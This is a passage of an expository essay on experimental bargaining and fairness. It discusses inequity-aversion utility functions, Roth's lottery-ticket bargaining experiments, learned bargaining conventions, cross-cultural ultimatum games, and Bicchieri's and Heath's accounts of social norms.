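Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a different function in 2000. In their model, people care about how much money they get and about their share of the total, and they like that share best when it equals the others' average. For two players, this is much like disliking the gap between them. The models differ when there are three people. Suppose Ben has 5 coins, and the other two have either 5 each or 9 and 1. Ben's share is a third in both cases, so a Bolton–Ockenfels function ranks them equally. A Fehr–Schmidt function ranks the first higher, because in the second Ben minds being behind one person and ahead of the other.

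Bolton and Ockenfels's model also implies that people stop rejecting unfair offers as the stakes rise, which is roughly what happened in the Indian villages. The model fits this result better than the Fehr–Schmidt function does.

In 2002 Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed that people put weight on each other's payoffs, and that this weight depends on who is ahead. If Ben puts weight *w* on Ann's coins and 1 − *w* on his own, his utility is (1 − *w*)*b* + *wa*. The Fehr–Schmidt function for two players is a special case, in which *w* equals β when Ben is ahead and −α when he is behind. A negative weight means Ben likes to see Ann lose coins. Charness and Rabin thought the weight is usually positive whether a person is ahead or behind, but larger when the other person is worse off.

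The two versions predict different choices when Ben can pick either 5 coins each or 5 for himself and 9 for Ann. In the Fehr–Schmidt version, he chooses 5 each if α is above 0. If his utility function instead puts a positive weight on Ann's coins, he lets her have 9. Charness and Rabin tested such choices in simple games and found that people cared more about raising payoffs, especially low ones, than about reducing differences. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the wish to increase a group's total payoff matters in these and other experiments, but they also point to experiments in which many people choose equality.

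If Ben puts a positive weight on everyone's payoff, he will never reject a positive offer in the ultimatum game, because rejection makes both players poorer. The distributional part of the function that best fits people's generosity therefore doesn't explain rejections by itself. To explain them, Charness and Rabin added a term that lowers the weight Ben gives to Ann's payoff if she has behaved badly. Because this term depends on Ann's behavior, the function ranges over wide outcomes.

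People may not have a single taste for fairness. Chapman and colleagues reported in 2018 that measures of prosocial behaviour fall into three nearly unrelated groups. If so, two parameters estimated from the offers a person rejects probably won't predict how that person behaves in other situations where fairness matters. A utility function could have more parameters, but each one makes the function easier to fit to past behaviour and harder to test.

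Some evidence counts against every function over narrow outcomes, whatever its parameters. Capraro and colleagues describe a study by Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues in which responders refused offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff", although the money was the same. The wording seems to have changed what people considered morally right. In another experiment, people chose between equal payoffs for three people and unequal payoffs with a larger total. More of them chose the larger total when it was labelled "more generous", and more chose the equal payoffs when those were labelled "more fair".

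Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that proposers who earned the role by doing better in a quiz offered less than proposers chosen at random, at stakes of both $10 and $100. They may have felt entitled to more, or expected responders to accept less. If responders do accept less from proposers who earned the role, their utility function has to depend on more than the final amounts. It also has to account for how responders judge the proposer's intentions and alternatives.

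### Binmore and Shaked's criticism

In 2009 the game theorists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised the evidence for the Fehr–Schmidt function. They argued that data from the ultimatum game do not determine how many people have each value of α and β, so Fehr and Schmidt had to choose the proportions. Fehr and Schmidt used other proportions in three later papers on employment contracts and similar arrangements. Binmore and Shaked saw this as changing the parameters whenever this was needed to fit new data.

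Fehr and Schmidt reply that they never claimed to have found the only proportions that fit, and that they had called their original test "rather crude". They changed the proportions to make the mathematics manageable, because the contract games have several stages and players don't know each other's types. Their simplified version has two types of people, 60 percent who are selfish and 40 percent who have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. They used it unchanged in all three contract papers.

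The change is larger than the word "simplification" suggests. Under the original proportions, 70 percent of responders reject an offer of 20 percent and 10 percent reject an offer of 35 percent. Under the later ones, 40 percent reject each offer. The two versions therefore make quite different predictions for the game that Fehr and Schmidt used to choose the original proportions. This supports Binmore and Shaked's point that the parameters are not well established, though it doesn't make the later papers wrong, since they were meant to interpret the contract games, not to test inequity aversion.

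The simplified model predicted behavior reasonably well in one of those games. Employers could offer a generous wage in advance and hope for hard work, or promise a bonus that they were free not to pay. The model predicted that all employers would choose the bonus contract, and 87.8 percent did. It predicted the average wage of 15.0 exactly, and its predicted average effort of 5.4 was close to the actual 5.2. The average bonus was 10.4, well above the predicted 6.2. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that many employers paid something between nothing and an equalizing bonus, and that some paid inconsistently from one round to the next.

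Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain such behaviour with social norms. They think people come to the laboratory with several norms, and that the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one. If the resulting behaviour is close to a Nash equilibrium, as in the ultimatum game, it lasts. Otherwise people gradually move towards an equilibrium.

Fehr and Schmidt object that this account can explain any division in the ultimatum game. Every division is a Nash equilibrium, so a theorist can choose a norm to fit the result after seeing it. They contrast this account with their own prediction for a market game, in which several proposers make offers to one responder, who can accept or reject the highest offer. When Roth and three coauthors ran both games in four countries in 1991, the responder got practically everything in the market game but a much more equal share in the ultimatum game.

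The Fehr–Schmidt function predicts this difference without any change in people's tastes. In the ultimatum game, a proposer can make the result roughly equal by making a fair offer. In the market game, a proposer who bids less than a competitor gets nothing and still ends up behind the responder. Even proposers who greatly dislike inequality therefore outbid each other until the responder gets the whole sum. Explaining the same results by norms would require saying in advance why people apply one norm when there is a single proposer and another when there are several.

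This reply is strong where the function gives a definite prediction, but the function doesn't always give one. In a public-goods game, players decide how much money to put into a pool that benefits all of them, and in one version they can then pay to punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt show that if enough players dislike inequality and are willing to punish, everyone contributing the same amount can be an equilibrium, whether that amount is nothing, everything they have, or anything in between. Binmore and Shaked had pointed out that people contribute less when they are grouped with strangers each time. Fehr and Schmidt correctly answer that their model is compatible with this, but it is also compatible with almost any other level of contribution. They criticize explanations by norms for the same fault.

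### Two fair-minded players in the demand game

In the ultimatum game, inequity aversion and backward reasoning together usually determine the division. If Ann knows that Ben's α is 1 and her own β is below one half, she offers him one third and he accepts. If her β is above one half, she offers him half. Any remaining uncertainty is about the other player's preferences.

The demand game has no order of moves to help. Suppose Ann and Ben each have an α of 1 and a β below 1, and they name shares that add up to the whole sum. Ben names the smaller share, *s*, and Ann names 1 − *s*. Ben's utility is then

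*s* − (1 − 2*s*) = 3*s* − 1.

If he names more, the two demands exceed the total and both get nothing, which is worth 0 to him. So he gains nothing by naming more as long as 3*s* − 1 is at least 0, which means *s* is at least one third. He also has no reason to name less, since Ann would still get only what she named, and he would lose money and fall further behind her.

Ann would lose everything by demanding more. If she demands slightly less, the money she gives up goes to nobody. Each unit she gives up narrows the gap by one unit, which is worth only β to her, and β is less than 1, so she keeps her demand. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, so every division that gives each player between one third and two thirds is a Nash equilibrium.

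With 10 whole coins, this leaves three divisions (6–4, 5–5 and 4–6), compared with eleven for players who want only coins. Neither player's utility function determines which of the three they will reach.

How serious this is depends on β. If Ann and Ben both have a β above one half, both like the even split best. The other divisions are still equilibria, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone, but both would prefer to switch to the even split together. If either player has a β below one half, that player prefers to get more than half, and they have something to bargain over. In Fehr and Schmidt's original proportions, 60 percent of people have a β below one half. If people meet at random, 84 percent of pairs will include at least one such person.

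All four bargaining rules introduced earlier give an even split for two identical players, so a defender of the classical view could argue that such players will split the sum evenly. But Ann gains by following a rule only if Ben follows it too, and their utilities don't ensure that he will. The rules can also give different splits when the players' tastes differ. Suppose Ann is selfish and Ben has an α of 1 and a β of 0.25. The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules still give an even split, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ben about 54 percent.

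A stronger dislike of inequality would narrow the range further. With an α of 4, both players need at least 44 percent, and with an α of 10, at least 48 percent. The range would then be too small to matter much. But people with an α this high would also reject 40 percent in the ultimatum game, which real responders almost always accept.

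## Bargaining over lottery tickets

An experimenter has to know the players' utilities to test whether something other than their utility functions determines which division they reach. Early bargaining experimenters treated money as utility. In 1975 Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had ten pairs of students sit face to face and divide 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one student and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs split the chips 40 to 20, which gave both students 40 cents. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, point out that Nash's rule predicts 30 chips each. According to *Nash Bargaining*, such experiments did not persuade game theorists, because their theory treats all differences between people as differences in utility, and the experimenters had assumed that everyone had the same utility function.

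### Tickets as utilities

In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf published an experiment that avoids this objection. Suppose Ann can win $20 and Ben can win $5. They have 100 lottery tickets to divide, and each ticket gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning that person's own prize. If they don't agree before a deadline, both get nothing. Roth and Malouf called this a binary lottery game, because each player can end up with only one of two amounts.

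We are free to set Ann's utility at 0 for winning nothing and at 1 for winning $20. If she holds a fraction *p* of the tickets, her expected utility is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

which is her share of the tickets. Ben's is his share, although his prize is smaller. It doesn't matter how cautious either of them is, because, as Roth explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (1986), attitudes to risk affect only choices that involve three or more possible results.

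The feasible utilities are therefore all pairs that add up to at most 1, and disagreement gives both players 0. This problem is symmetric, so Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give each player 50 tickets, whatever the prizes. The players can see how many tickets each would get, so they know all the utilities even if they don't know each other's prizes. Any theory that uses only utilities therefore predicts that telling the players each other's prizes will change nothing. This prediction also requires that each player care only about their own payoff, an assumption *Nash Bargaining* states explicitly.

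Ann and Ben might consider two agreements fair. If they take 50 tickets each, they have equal chances of winning, but Ann would win $10 on average and Ben only $2.50. If Ann takes 20 tickets and Ben takes 80, each would win $4 on average. The egalitarian rule gives the 50/50 split if we measure gains in tickets and the 20/80 split if we measure them in dollars.

### What happened when players knew the prizes

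In the 1979 experiment, players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged proposals and messages without learning who their opponents were. Each played four games against different people. In two games, both prizes were $1. In the other two, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own.

When the prizes differed and players knew only their own, they divided the tickets almost equally, with an average gap of 2.5 tickets or less. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets than the other on average, or 21.6 more in the game where the rules limited the other player to 60. A gap of 50 would have equalized expected money. These averages combine two clusters, since agreements tended to be near either equal chances or equal expected money. Knowing both prizes changed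 the agreements players reached, even though it did not change their utilities.

Roth at first expected ordinary game theory to explain this. A player who knows both prizes can send messages that a less informed player can't, such as "your prize is three times mine", and so has more strategies. Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested this idea in 1981 by stating the prizes in "chips", which players could exchange for money. Players always knew the number and value of the chips in their own prize. In the low-information condition they knew nothing about the other prize, in the intermediate condition they knew its number of chips, and in the high-information condition they also knew what those chips were worth.

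Players in the intermediate condition could use every argument about chips that earlier players had used about dollars. If those arguments explained the 1979 result, the player with fewer chips should have received more tickets. The experimenters expected this, but *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that pairs split the tickets about equally, much like pairs in the low-information condition. Agreements moved towards equal expected money only when players knew what each other's chips were worth.

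Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then tested whose knowledge mattered. In every pair, one player could win $20 and the other $5. The experiment had eight conditions, which combined four cases of who knew both prizes (neither player, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or both) with two sets of instructions. For half the pairs, the instructions made it common knowledge who knew both prizes, meaning that both players knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. The other players were told only that their opponent might or might not know both prizes.

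| Who knew both prizes | Most common agreements ($20 player/$5 player) | Disagreements with common knowledge | Disagreements without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50/50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50/50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50/50 and 20/80 | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 50/50 and 20/80 | 17% | 26% |

The 20/80 agreement became common only when the $5 player knew both prizes. What the $20 player knew made little difference to the terms.

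Players failed to agree most often, 33 percent of the time, when only the $5 player knew both prizes, but that player didn't know the other lacked this information. According to Roth, a $20 player who doubted the claim "my prize is only $5" was being honest, but the $5 player couldn't tell this doubt from a bargaining trick.

Without common knowledge, $5 players who knew both prizes got more tickets when they reached an agreement than $5 players who knew only their own prize, but they reached one less often. These effects cancelled out, so their average payoff was no higher. For example, 50 tickets with an 8 percent risk of disagreement are worth as much as about 69 tickets with a 33 percent risk. Roth concludes that the $5 players' hopes weren't unrealistic, since they couldn't have done better by behaving like the $5 players in another condition.

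### Doubts about the lottery method

The design assumes that people want as many tickets as possible on average, and several later experiments tested this assumption. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in lottery tickets and another in money, and found that the group paid in tickets departed further from maximizing its average payoff. In *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013), however, Glenn Harrison and two coauthors found that paying people in tickets moved their choices significantly towards the theoretical prediction.

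Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people two standard tests of risk attitudes and paid them in tokens that each added one percentage point to their chance of winning 5 euros. In one test, people could take 38 tokens for certain or toss a coin for either 72 or 16, among other options. The coin toss gives a 44 percent chance of the prize, so anyone who wants the prize should choose it over the certain 38. In fact, 34 percent chose it, and 58 percent chose a safer option with a lower chance of winning. In the other test, 17 percent made the choices that maximized their chance of winning. The results didn't differ significantly from those of earlier experiments in the same laboratory that paid in money. A later version of the study by Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) reached the same conclusion.

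These results make it doubtful that a player's utility exactly equals their share of tickets. They matter less for the comparison between informed and uninformed players. Learning that Ann's prize is $20 shouldn't change how Ben feels about risk, so if he cares only about his own prize, any distortion should be the same in both conditions.

Roth and his coauthors repeatedly found the effect of information, including in a version without lotteries. Roth and Malouf had pairs divide chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 3 cents to the other. When players knew both values, the 1-cent player got on average 35 to 52 more chips than the other player, depending on the game. When they knew only their own value, the difference was less than 4 chips. But these experiments came from one group, and Camerer, Chen and colleagues write in *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*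 (2019) that experiments on free-form bargaining almost disappeared from economics once theorists turned to games with fixed rules.

### If players care about each other's money

A defender of utility functions can reject the assumption that players care only about their own payoff. If Ben dislikes having less than Ann, his utility depends on her prize as well as on his share of the tickets, so he has a reason to bargain differently once he knows what her prize is.

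We can test this defence with the Fehr–Schmidt function. Suppose for now that Ben compares expected amounts of money. The 50/50 agreement gives him $2.50 and Ann $10, so it is worth 2.5 − 7.5α to him, and he prefers disagreement if α is above one third. If α is 1, he needs at least two thirds of the tickets. Each ticket Ann gives Ben reduces her expected money by 20 cents and the gap between them by 25 cents. She therefore gains from giving him tickets only if her β is above 0.8, but none of the four types that Fehr and Schmidt assumed has a β above 0.6.

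This function fits much of the evidence. As it predicts, agreements moved towards equal expected money when the $5 player knew both prizes, and the $20 player's knowledge made little difference. The function also fits Crawford's report that when only the $20 players knew both prizes, they usually refused to reveal their own. Crawford takes this secrecy as evidence against the idea that people simply try to be fair. It is evidence that the $20 players were not generous, but people who mind being behind much more than being ahead would also keep their prizes secret.

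The chips result is also consistent with a taste for equal money, provided that players didn't treat the number of chips as a guide to the money. Someone who dislikes unequal money has no reason to want equal chips if the chips may be worth different amounts. The experimenters arranged the games so that the player with more chips had the larger money prize in only half of them. The 1981 experiment therefore counts against the explanation based on available messages, but not against the one based on a taste for equal money.

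The two peaks are harder to explain, because if everyone had the same tastes, there should be one typical compromise. But people's tastes differ. If Ann and Ben want only money, Nash's rule gives them 50 tickets each. If Ann wants only money and Ben has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, the rule gives Ben exactly 80, because any more would put him ahead of Ann and make him worse off. With Fehr and Schmidt's original proportions of types, Ben would get 50 to 55 tickets in 18 percent of pairs and 79 or 80 in the rest.

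Differences in taste can therefore produce two clusters, which weakens the peaks as evidence against the defence. However, the calculation fits the results only roughly. It gives Ben an average of about 75 tickets, while Crawford puts the actual averages about halfway between the two agreements in the first two experiments and more than halfway towards equal expected money in the third. The calculation also assumes that the players follow Nash's rule and that they know each other's tastes, although they are strangers communicating through a computer.

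Disagreements are a further problem. Players who know each other's utilities and follow Nash's rule always agree. If they don't know how much the other minds inequality, some pairs will fail to agree, much as some proposers in the ultimatum game offer too little. But when only the $5 player knew both prizes, players failed to agree 19 percent of the time if this was common knowledge and 33 percent of the time if it was not, although the prizes and the players' knowledge of them were the same. To explain the difference, we need to know what the players believed about each other, which is not part of their utility functions.

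Another result is evidence against a strong dislike of being behind. In one game that Roth and Malouf describe, one player could receive at most 60 tickets and the other at most 30. They could agree on 30 each, which wasted tickets, or on 60 and 30. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60 and 30. If the player limited to 30 had minded being behind and assumed that the prizes were equal, that player would have preferred 30 each and could have held out for it. The players didn't know each other's prizes, so this is only indirect evidence about their attitude to money.

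The defence also has trouble with the idea that a utility function over narrow outcomes is enough. Expected money is not a final result. Under the 20/80 agreement, Ann may win $20 while Ben wins nothing, or Ben may win $5 while Ann wins nothing. Suppose Ben has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, dislikes gaps in the money they actually receive, and the two lotteries are drawn separately. His expected utility is then

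0.16 × (5 − 15) + 0.04 × (0 − 20) + 0.64 × (5 − 3) = −1.12.

The three terms cover the cases in which both win, only Ann wins and only Ben wins. If neither wins, he gets 0. He would rather have no agreement than the one that gives them equal expected money. To explain why 20/80 is attractive, the utility function has to respond to each player's chances as well as to who ends up with what, so it has to range over wide outcomes.

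Roth and Malouf had anticipated the general defence. They deliberately defined a player's utility by that player's own lottery, whatever the opponent received, because no experiment could refute a bargaining theory if its defenders could reinterpret the utilities after seeing the result. Their argument is a good reason not to adjust utilities after the fact, but it doesn't rule out including a taste measured beforehand. An experimenter could estimate each person's α and β from an ultimatum game and then use them to predict how that person divides lottery tickets.

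### Fairness as a bargaining position

On Roth's reading, information about the prizes changes which demands the players find credible. Ben can defend a demand for 80 tickets, but not one for 71, by saying that it would give them equal money, and Ann knows that he might really hold out for it. The two common agreements are focal points, options that stand out enough for people to expect each other to settle on them. On this reading, prizes stated in chips had little effect because an equal number of chips has no such importance outside the laboratory. Roth and Schoumaker infer that the information changes players' expectations of what their opponents will accept, and they later tested this by manipulating expectations directly.

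Crawford turns this into a ranking of fairness norms. In this ranking, players equalize money if both know enough to do so, tickets if they don't, and chips only if they can do neither. This accounts for the even split of tickets in the intermediate condition of the 1981 experiment, where players could have equalized expected chips instead.

Crawford's ranking also fits a result from the experiment where players divided chips directly. In some games, each chip for the second player used up two that the first could have had, so the first could receive at most 150 chips and the second at most 75. Nash's rule gives the first player 75 chips and the second 37.5, if each values additional chips equally. Players who knew only their own chips' value instead took about 50 each. Players who wanted equal money could have chosen this division if both assumed that the other's chips were worth the same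 as their own. But if players in the 1981 experiment had wanted equal money and made that assumption, they should have given more tickets to the player whose prize contained fewer chips, and they didn't. Crawford's ranking fits both results without any guesses about money, though Crawford constructed it after seeing at least the 1981 result.

If the ranking is right, neither player needs to value the norm for its own sake. When it was common knowledge that only the $20 player knew both prizes, many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, yet most settled for 50 tickets. Crawford's explanation is that they had no other agreement to point to and didn't want to risk getting nothing.

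Norms can also cause disagreements when two of them apply. Roth proposed a model of this in 1985, which Crawford describes as a demand game restricted to the agreements that the norms support. In a simple version, Ann demands either 50 or 20 tickets, and Ben demands either 50 or 80. If she demands 50 and he demands 80, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the two demands:

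- Ben gets 50 for certain by demanding 50, so a demand for 80 must succeed five times in eight. Ann therefore demands 20 with probability 5/8 and 50 with probability 3/8.
- Ann gets 20 for certain by demanding 20, so a demand for 50 must succeed two times in five. Ben therefore demands 50 with probability 2/5 and 80 with probability 3/5.

The players disagree with probability 3/8 × 3/5, or 22.5 percent. When both players knew both prizes, the actual rates were 17 and 26 percent. This version also implies that both players back down a quarter of the time and leave 30 tickets unclaimed, which is unlikely when they can keep talking until the deadline. Crawford adds that the disagreement rate in a larger 1988 experiment varied in ways that Roth's model doesn't fully explain.

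## Bargainers who learned to expect different divisions

Players who know each other's prizes divide lottery tickets differently from players who don't, and Roth suspected that this is because knowing the prizes changes what they expect of each other. If so, the fairness norm behind a division may be only a convention, like keeping to one side of the road. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained conventions as regularities that people follow because they expect others to follow them. If fairness norms are conventions of this kind, Dacyn's premise that whatever settles a bargain must be a value is false.

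The economist Thomas Schelling showed around 1960 that people can coordinate even without an established rule. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station was their focal point. Bargaining differs in that Ann and Ben each want the focal point that gives them more, while two people trying to meet don't much care where.

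### Fifteen games against a computer

Roth and Schoumaker tried to change players' expectations while keeping their prizes and possible moves the same. In every pair, one player could win $40 and the other $10, and they divided 100 lottery tickets between them. Each player first demanded a number of tickets. If the demands totaled 100 or less, both players got what they asked for. Otherwise, each chose, without seeing the other's choice, to repeat the demand or accept what the other had offered. If both repeated their demands, both got nothing.

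Suppose Ann, the $40 player, demands 50 tickets and Ben, the $10 player, demands 80. Ann gets 20 for certain if she accepts Ben's demand. If she repeats her own, she gets 50 if Ben backs down and nothing if he doesn't, so she should repeat it if she thinks he is less than 60 percent likely to repeat his. Ben gets 50 for certain if he accepts, so he should repeat his demand only if he thinks Ann is less than 37.5 percent likely to repeat hers. In a theory that John Harsanyi developed from earlier work by Frederik Zeuthen, both players expect the one with the lower limit to back down. Ben has the lower limit here, so he accepts the 50/50 split, which Nash's rule also gives. Roth and Schoumaker suspected that experience could lead players to expect a different division, and that they would then agree to it.

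Thirty students, in three groups of ten, played 25 games each. Two of the groups spent the first 15 games playing against a computer program that they believed was other students. In one group, the program steered players towards 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player, which gives both players the same expected winnings. It demanded 75 to 80 tickets in the $10 role and never backed down, and it accepted any offer of at least 20 in the $40 role. In the other, it steered players towards a 50/50 split by refusing to back down in the $40 role and accepting 50 in the $10 role. The third group, the control, played against people throughout.

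For the last ten games, all the students played against members of their own group. Each player could see how the other had bargained in games 11 to 15.

| Group | $40 player's average share | $10 player's average share | Disagreements in 50 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards 20/80 | 27.3 | 69.5 | 9 |
| Control | 43.2 | 55.7 | 15 |
| Steered towards 50/50 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 9 |

The averages cover only the games that ended in agreement, and they don't add up to 100 because some pairs left tickets unclaimed. The groups showed no sign of converging over the ten games. In the 50/50 group, every agreement gave the $40 player between 45 and 53 tickets. In the 20/80 group, only 5 of the 41 agreements were even splits. Players kept meeting opponents who had learned to expect the same division, so they had little reason to change.

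Expectations can therefore shift the division by more than 20 tickets when the prizes and rules stay the same. The students came from the same classes, so the groups probably started with similar tastes. Fifteen games might have changed those tastes, and a $40 player who had never won more than 25 tickets may have come to think 20/80 was right. But the division could shift without any change in tastes, because a $40 player who wants only money does best to accept 20 tickets when sure that the other player will insist on 80.

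### Where groups settled and what they called fair

Bargainers can change their customary division a little at a time, whereas a country can't switch gradually from driving on the left to driving on the right. *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) used this difference to study how long a learned division lasts. Groups of 12 students played a demand game with changing partners, and each student was sometimes player 1 and sometimes player 2. They played for lottery tickets, each worth a 1 percent chance of $10. Player 1 could get at most 10 tickets in a game and player 2 at most 5, and the limits on what they could get together were uneven enough that each of the four bargaining rules gave a different division.

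Each group first played ten practice games against simulated opponents whose demands moved towards one of these divisions. The students then played 40 games against each other. The last two columns of the table show how far the groups' median demands were, on average, from the division they had practised.

| Rule used in practice | Division (player 1, player 2) | Distance in first games between students | Distance in last games |
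|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4.1, 4.1) | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.8, 3.4) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nash | (8.4, 2.9) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Utilitarian | (9.9, 2.1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Groups abandoned the egalitarian and utilitarian divisions because the experimenters had changed the demand game so that demands slightly above the limit still had some chance of success. A player who asks for a little more therefore risks losing their whole share, and the player with less to lose has more reason to take that risk. The two players' incentives balance only near the division given by Nash's rule. Because players could change their demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, 12 equilibria remained, with player 1 demanding between 6.3 and 9.3 tickets. The egalitarian and utilitarian divisions lie outside this range.

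Practice still affected where the groups ended up. Groups that had practised the egalitarian division finished with median demands of 6.35 to 7.20 for player 1, compared with 8.00 to 8.55 for groups that had practised Nash's division. By then a typical player could gain only about a third of a cent per game by changing their demand. Expectations could therefore influence which equilibrium in the range a group reached, but they couldn't keep a group at a division when individual players gained by departing from it.

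The utilitarian groups moved away from the utilitarian division, even though all the students would have earned the most on average under it, because everyone played both roles. That division yields 12 tickets per game, compared with 11.3 under Nash's and 8.2 under the egalitarian one. A division that is best for everybody over the whole session can still fail if each person gains by changing their own demand.

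The students' display showed which demand would have earned the most against the other students' latest choices, and Binmore and colleagues accept that this may have encouraged them to maximize their winnings. Five further groups practised the egalitarian division and then played without this information, but they also moved away from that division.

After the last game, the students said what they thought would be a fair amount for each player. The groups' median answers rose almost one for one with their median final demands, which accounted for 73 percent of the variation between groups. The median fair amount for player 1 was between 5.55 and 7.10 tickets in groups that had practised the egalitarian division and about 8 in groups that had practised Nash's. Individual students' own final demands accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in their answers. Only 35 percent of the students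 thought that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, and the others considered it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one has.

About half an hour of play changed these answers, so they are hard to reconcile with a fixed taste for particular divisions. But the students may have used "fair" to mean little more than "normal here". They also had little reason to object to an unequal division, because everyone took turns being player 1.

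### Fifteen small-scale societies

People also grow up with different expectations. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported ultimatum games from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. Players divided about one or two days' wages, usually anonymously. Average offers ranged from 26 percent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia. In industrial societies, the average is usually about 44 percent.

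Responses to offers also varied. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 24 percent of all offers. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30 percent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones.

Average offers were higher in societies where people gained more from working with others outside the family and where they relied more on markets. These two economic features together explained 68 percent of the variation in average offers. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and relative wealth did not predict offers.

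Henrich and colleagues suggest that players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift puts a person under an obligation to the giver, which may explain why they turned down generous offers. Ache hunters in Paraguay leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to share out. In the game, 94 percent of Ache proposers offered more than 40 percent of the stake, although no Ache responder rejected an offer.

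A second round of experiments covered 15 populations, ten of them new. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich 2010) measured reliance on markets by the share of calories that households bought. Where this share was 20 percentage points higher, offers were about 2 percentage points higher in the ultimatum game and over 3 points higher in the dictator game. Christians and Muslims also offered more than followers of local religions, but this difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for continent.

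These differences could reflect tastes as well as expectations. Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009), in *Homo Æqualis*, used the second round of experiments to test whether societies differ only in how much their members dislike inequality. They modelled players with a utility function that had one parameter for this dislike, and derived five predictions about how behaviour should be related across games and roles. The data supported most of them. The exceptions suggested that some players also wanted revenge, were unsure what others would do, or used the game to signal something about themselves.

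Some players may also have doubted that their choices would stay secret. *Economic models are not evolutionary models*, a 2005 commentary on the first round, questions whether researchers could keep players anonymous in such small, close-knit groups. Players who expected their neighbours to find out might have made generous offers to protect their reputations.

### Binmore, Bicchieri and Heath on norms

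Binmore, who led the 1993 experiment, regards fairness as a device for choosing among equilibria. His *Economic Man—or Straw Man?* starts from the fact that people in a small community deal with each other repeatedly. If they can observe each other and care enough about the future, almost any division they might agree on can be an equilibrium. Ann, for example, shares today's catch with Ben because he would otherwise stop sharing his. People use a fairness norm to settle on one of the many equilibria, just as drivers use a traffic rule to settle on which side of the road to take. On this view, economists don't need to add a taste for fairness to anyone's utility function.

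Binmore attributes generosity in anonymous, one-time games to habits people bring from everyday life. In one experiment, the Orma of Kenya contributed generously to a common pool, and the researcher's assistants at once recognized the game as *harambee*, a local custom, enforced by the villagers themselves, of contributing to projects such as schools. If Binmore is right, such habits should fade as players learn that nobody in the experiment can reward or punish them. They mostly do fade in public-goods games, where about 90 percent of people contribute nothing after repeated play.

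The ultimatum game is a weaker test of Binmore's account. In one of his computer simulations of learning in the game, the typical division took about 60,000 rounds to change appreciably. If people learn that slowly, no experiment could last long enough to show whether refusals are a habit or a taste. A recent modelling paper, *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, notes that experiments across societies consistently fail to find people using any Nash equilibrium strategies. Ache proposers, for example, offered half to responders who would apparently have accepted much less. Binmore can reply that the proposers were following an equilibrium from their everyday lives, but that works only if something enforces sharing there, and ethnographers describe Ache sharing as free from fear of punishment.

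In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats norms as conditional preferences. Someone with such a preference wants to follow a rule if enough other people follow it and enough of them think one ought to. Some people also need to believe that others may punish them for breaking it. Following a social norm usually means giving something up, whereas for a convention such as driving on the left, believing that others follow it is enough because following it is already in one's interest.

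Bicchieri writes this preference into a utility function. Suppose the norm assigns Ben *N* coins and Ann offers him *x*. Accepting is then worth

*x* − *k* × max(*N* − *x*, 0)

to him, where *k* measures how much he cares about the norm. If the norm is an even split of 10 coins and Ann offers 2, accepting is worth 2 − 3*k*, so he refuses if *k* is above two thirds. In a town where the norm gives the younger person 3 coins, Ben would accept 3 from an older Ann without any sense of loss. A Fehr–Schmidt function with fixed parameters gives 3 coins out of 10 the same value in both towns.

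The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Following the Rules* (2008) that norms give people reasons that are not desires for outcomes. Decision theory distinguishes actions, states of the world and outcomes. People have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes, and Heath adds principles about actions. In his model, a person scores each action by the expected utility of its outcomes plus a weighted score for how appropriate the action is. Suppose Ann decides how to split 10 coins with Ben in a dictator game. She can keep them all and doesn't care how many he gets, but she may still give him 5 because she accepts a rule that one should share windfalls.

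Bicchieri and Heath can predict the same choice in a dictator game and still disagree about Ann's utility function, so her choice in one game cannot settle which description is right. On Bicchieri's account, Ann prefers to comply when others do, so a function over wide outcomes can include the norm. On Heath's account, that function would misdescribe her reasons, because she wants the coins and follows the rule anyway.

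### Norms that are cheap to enforce

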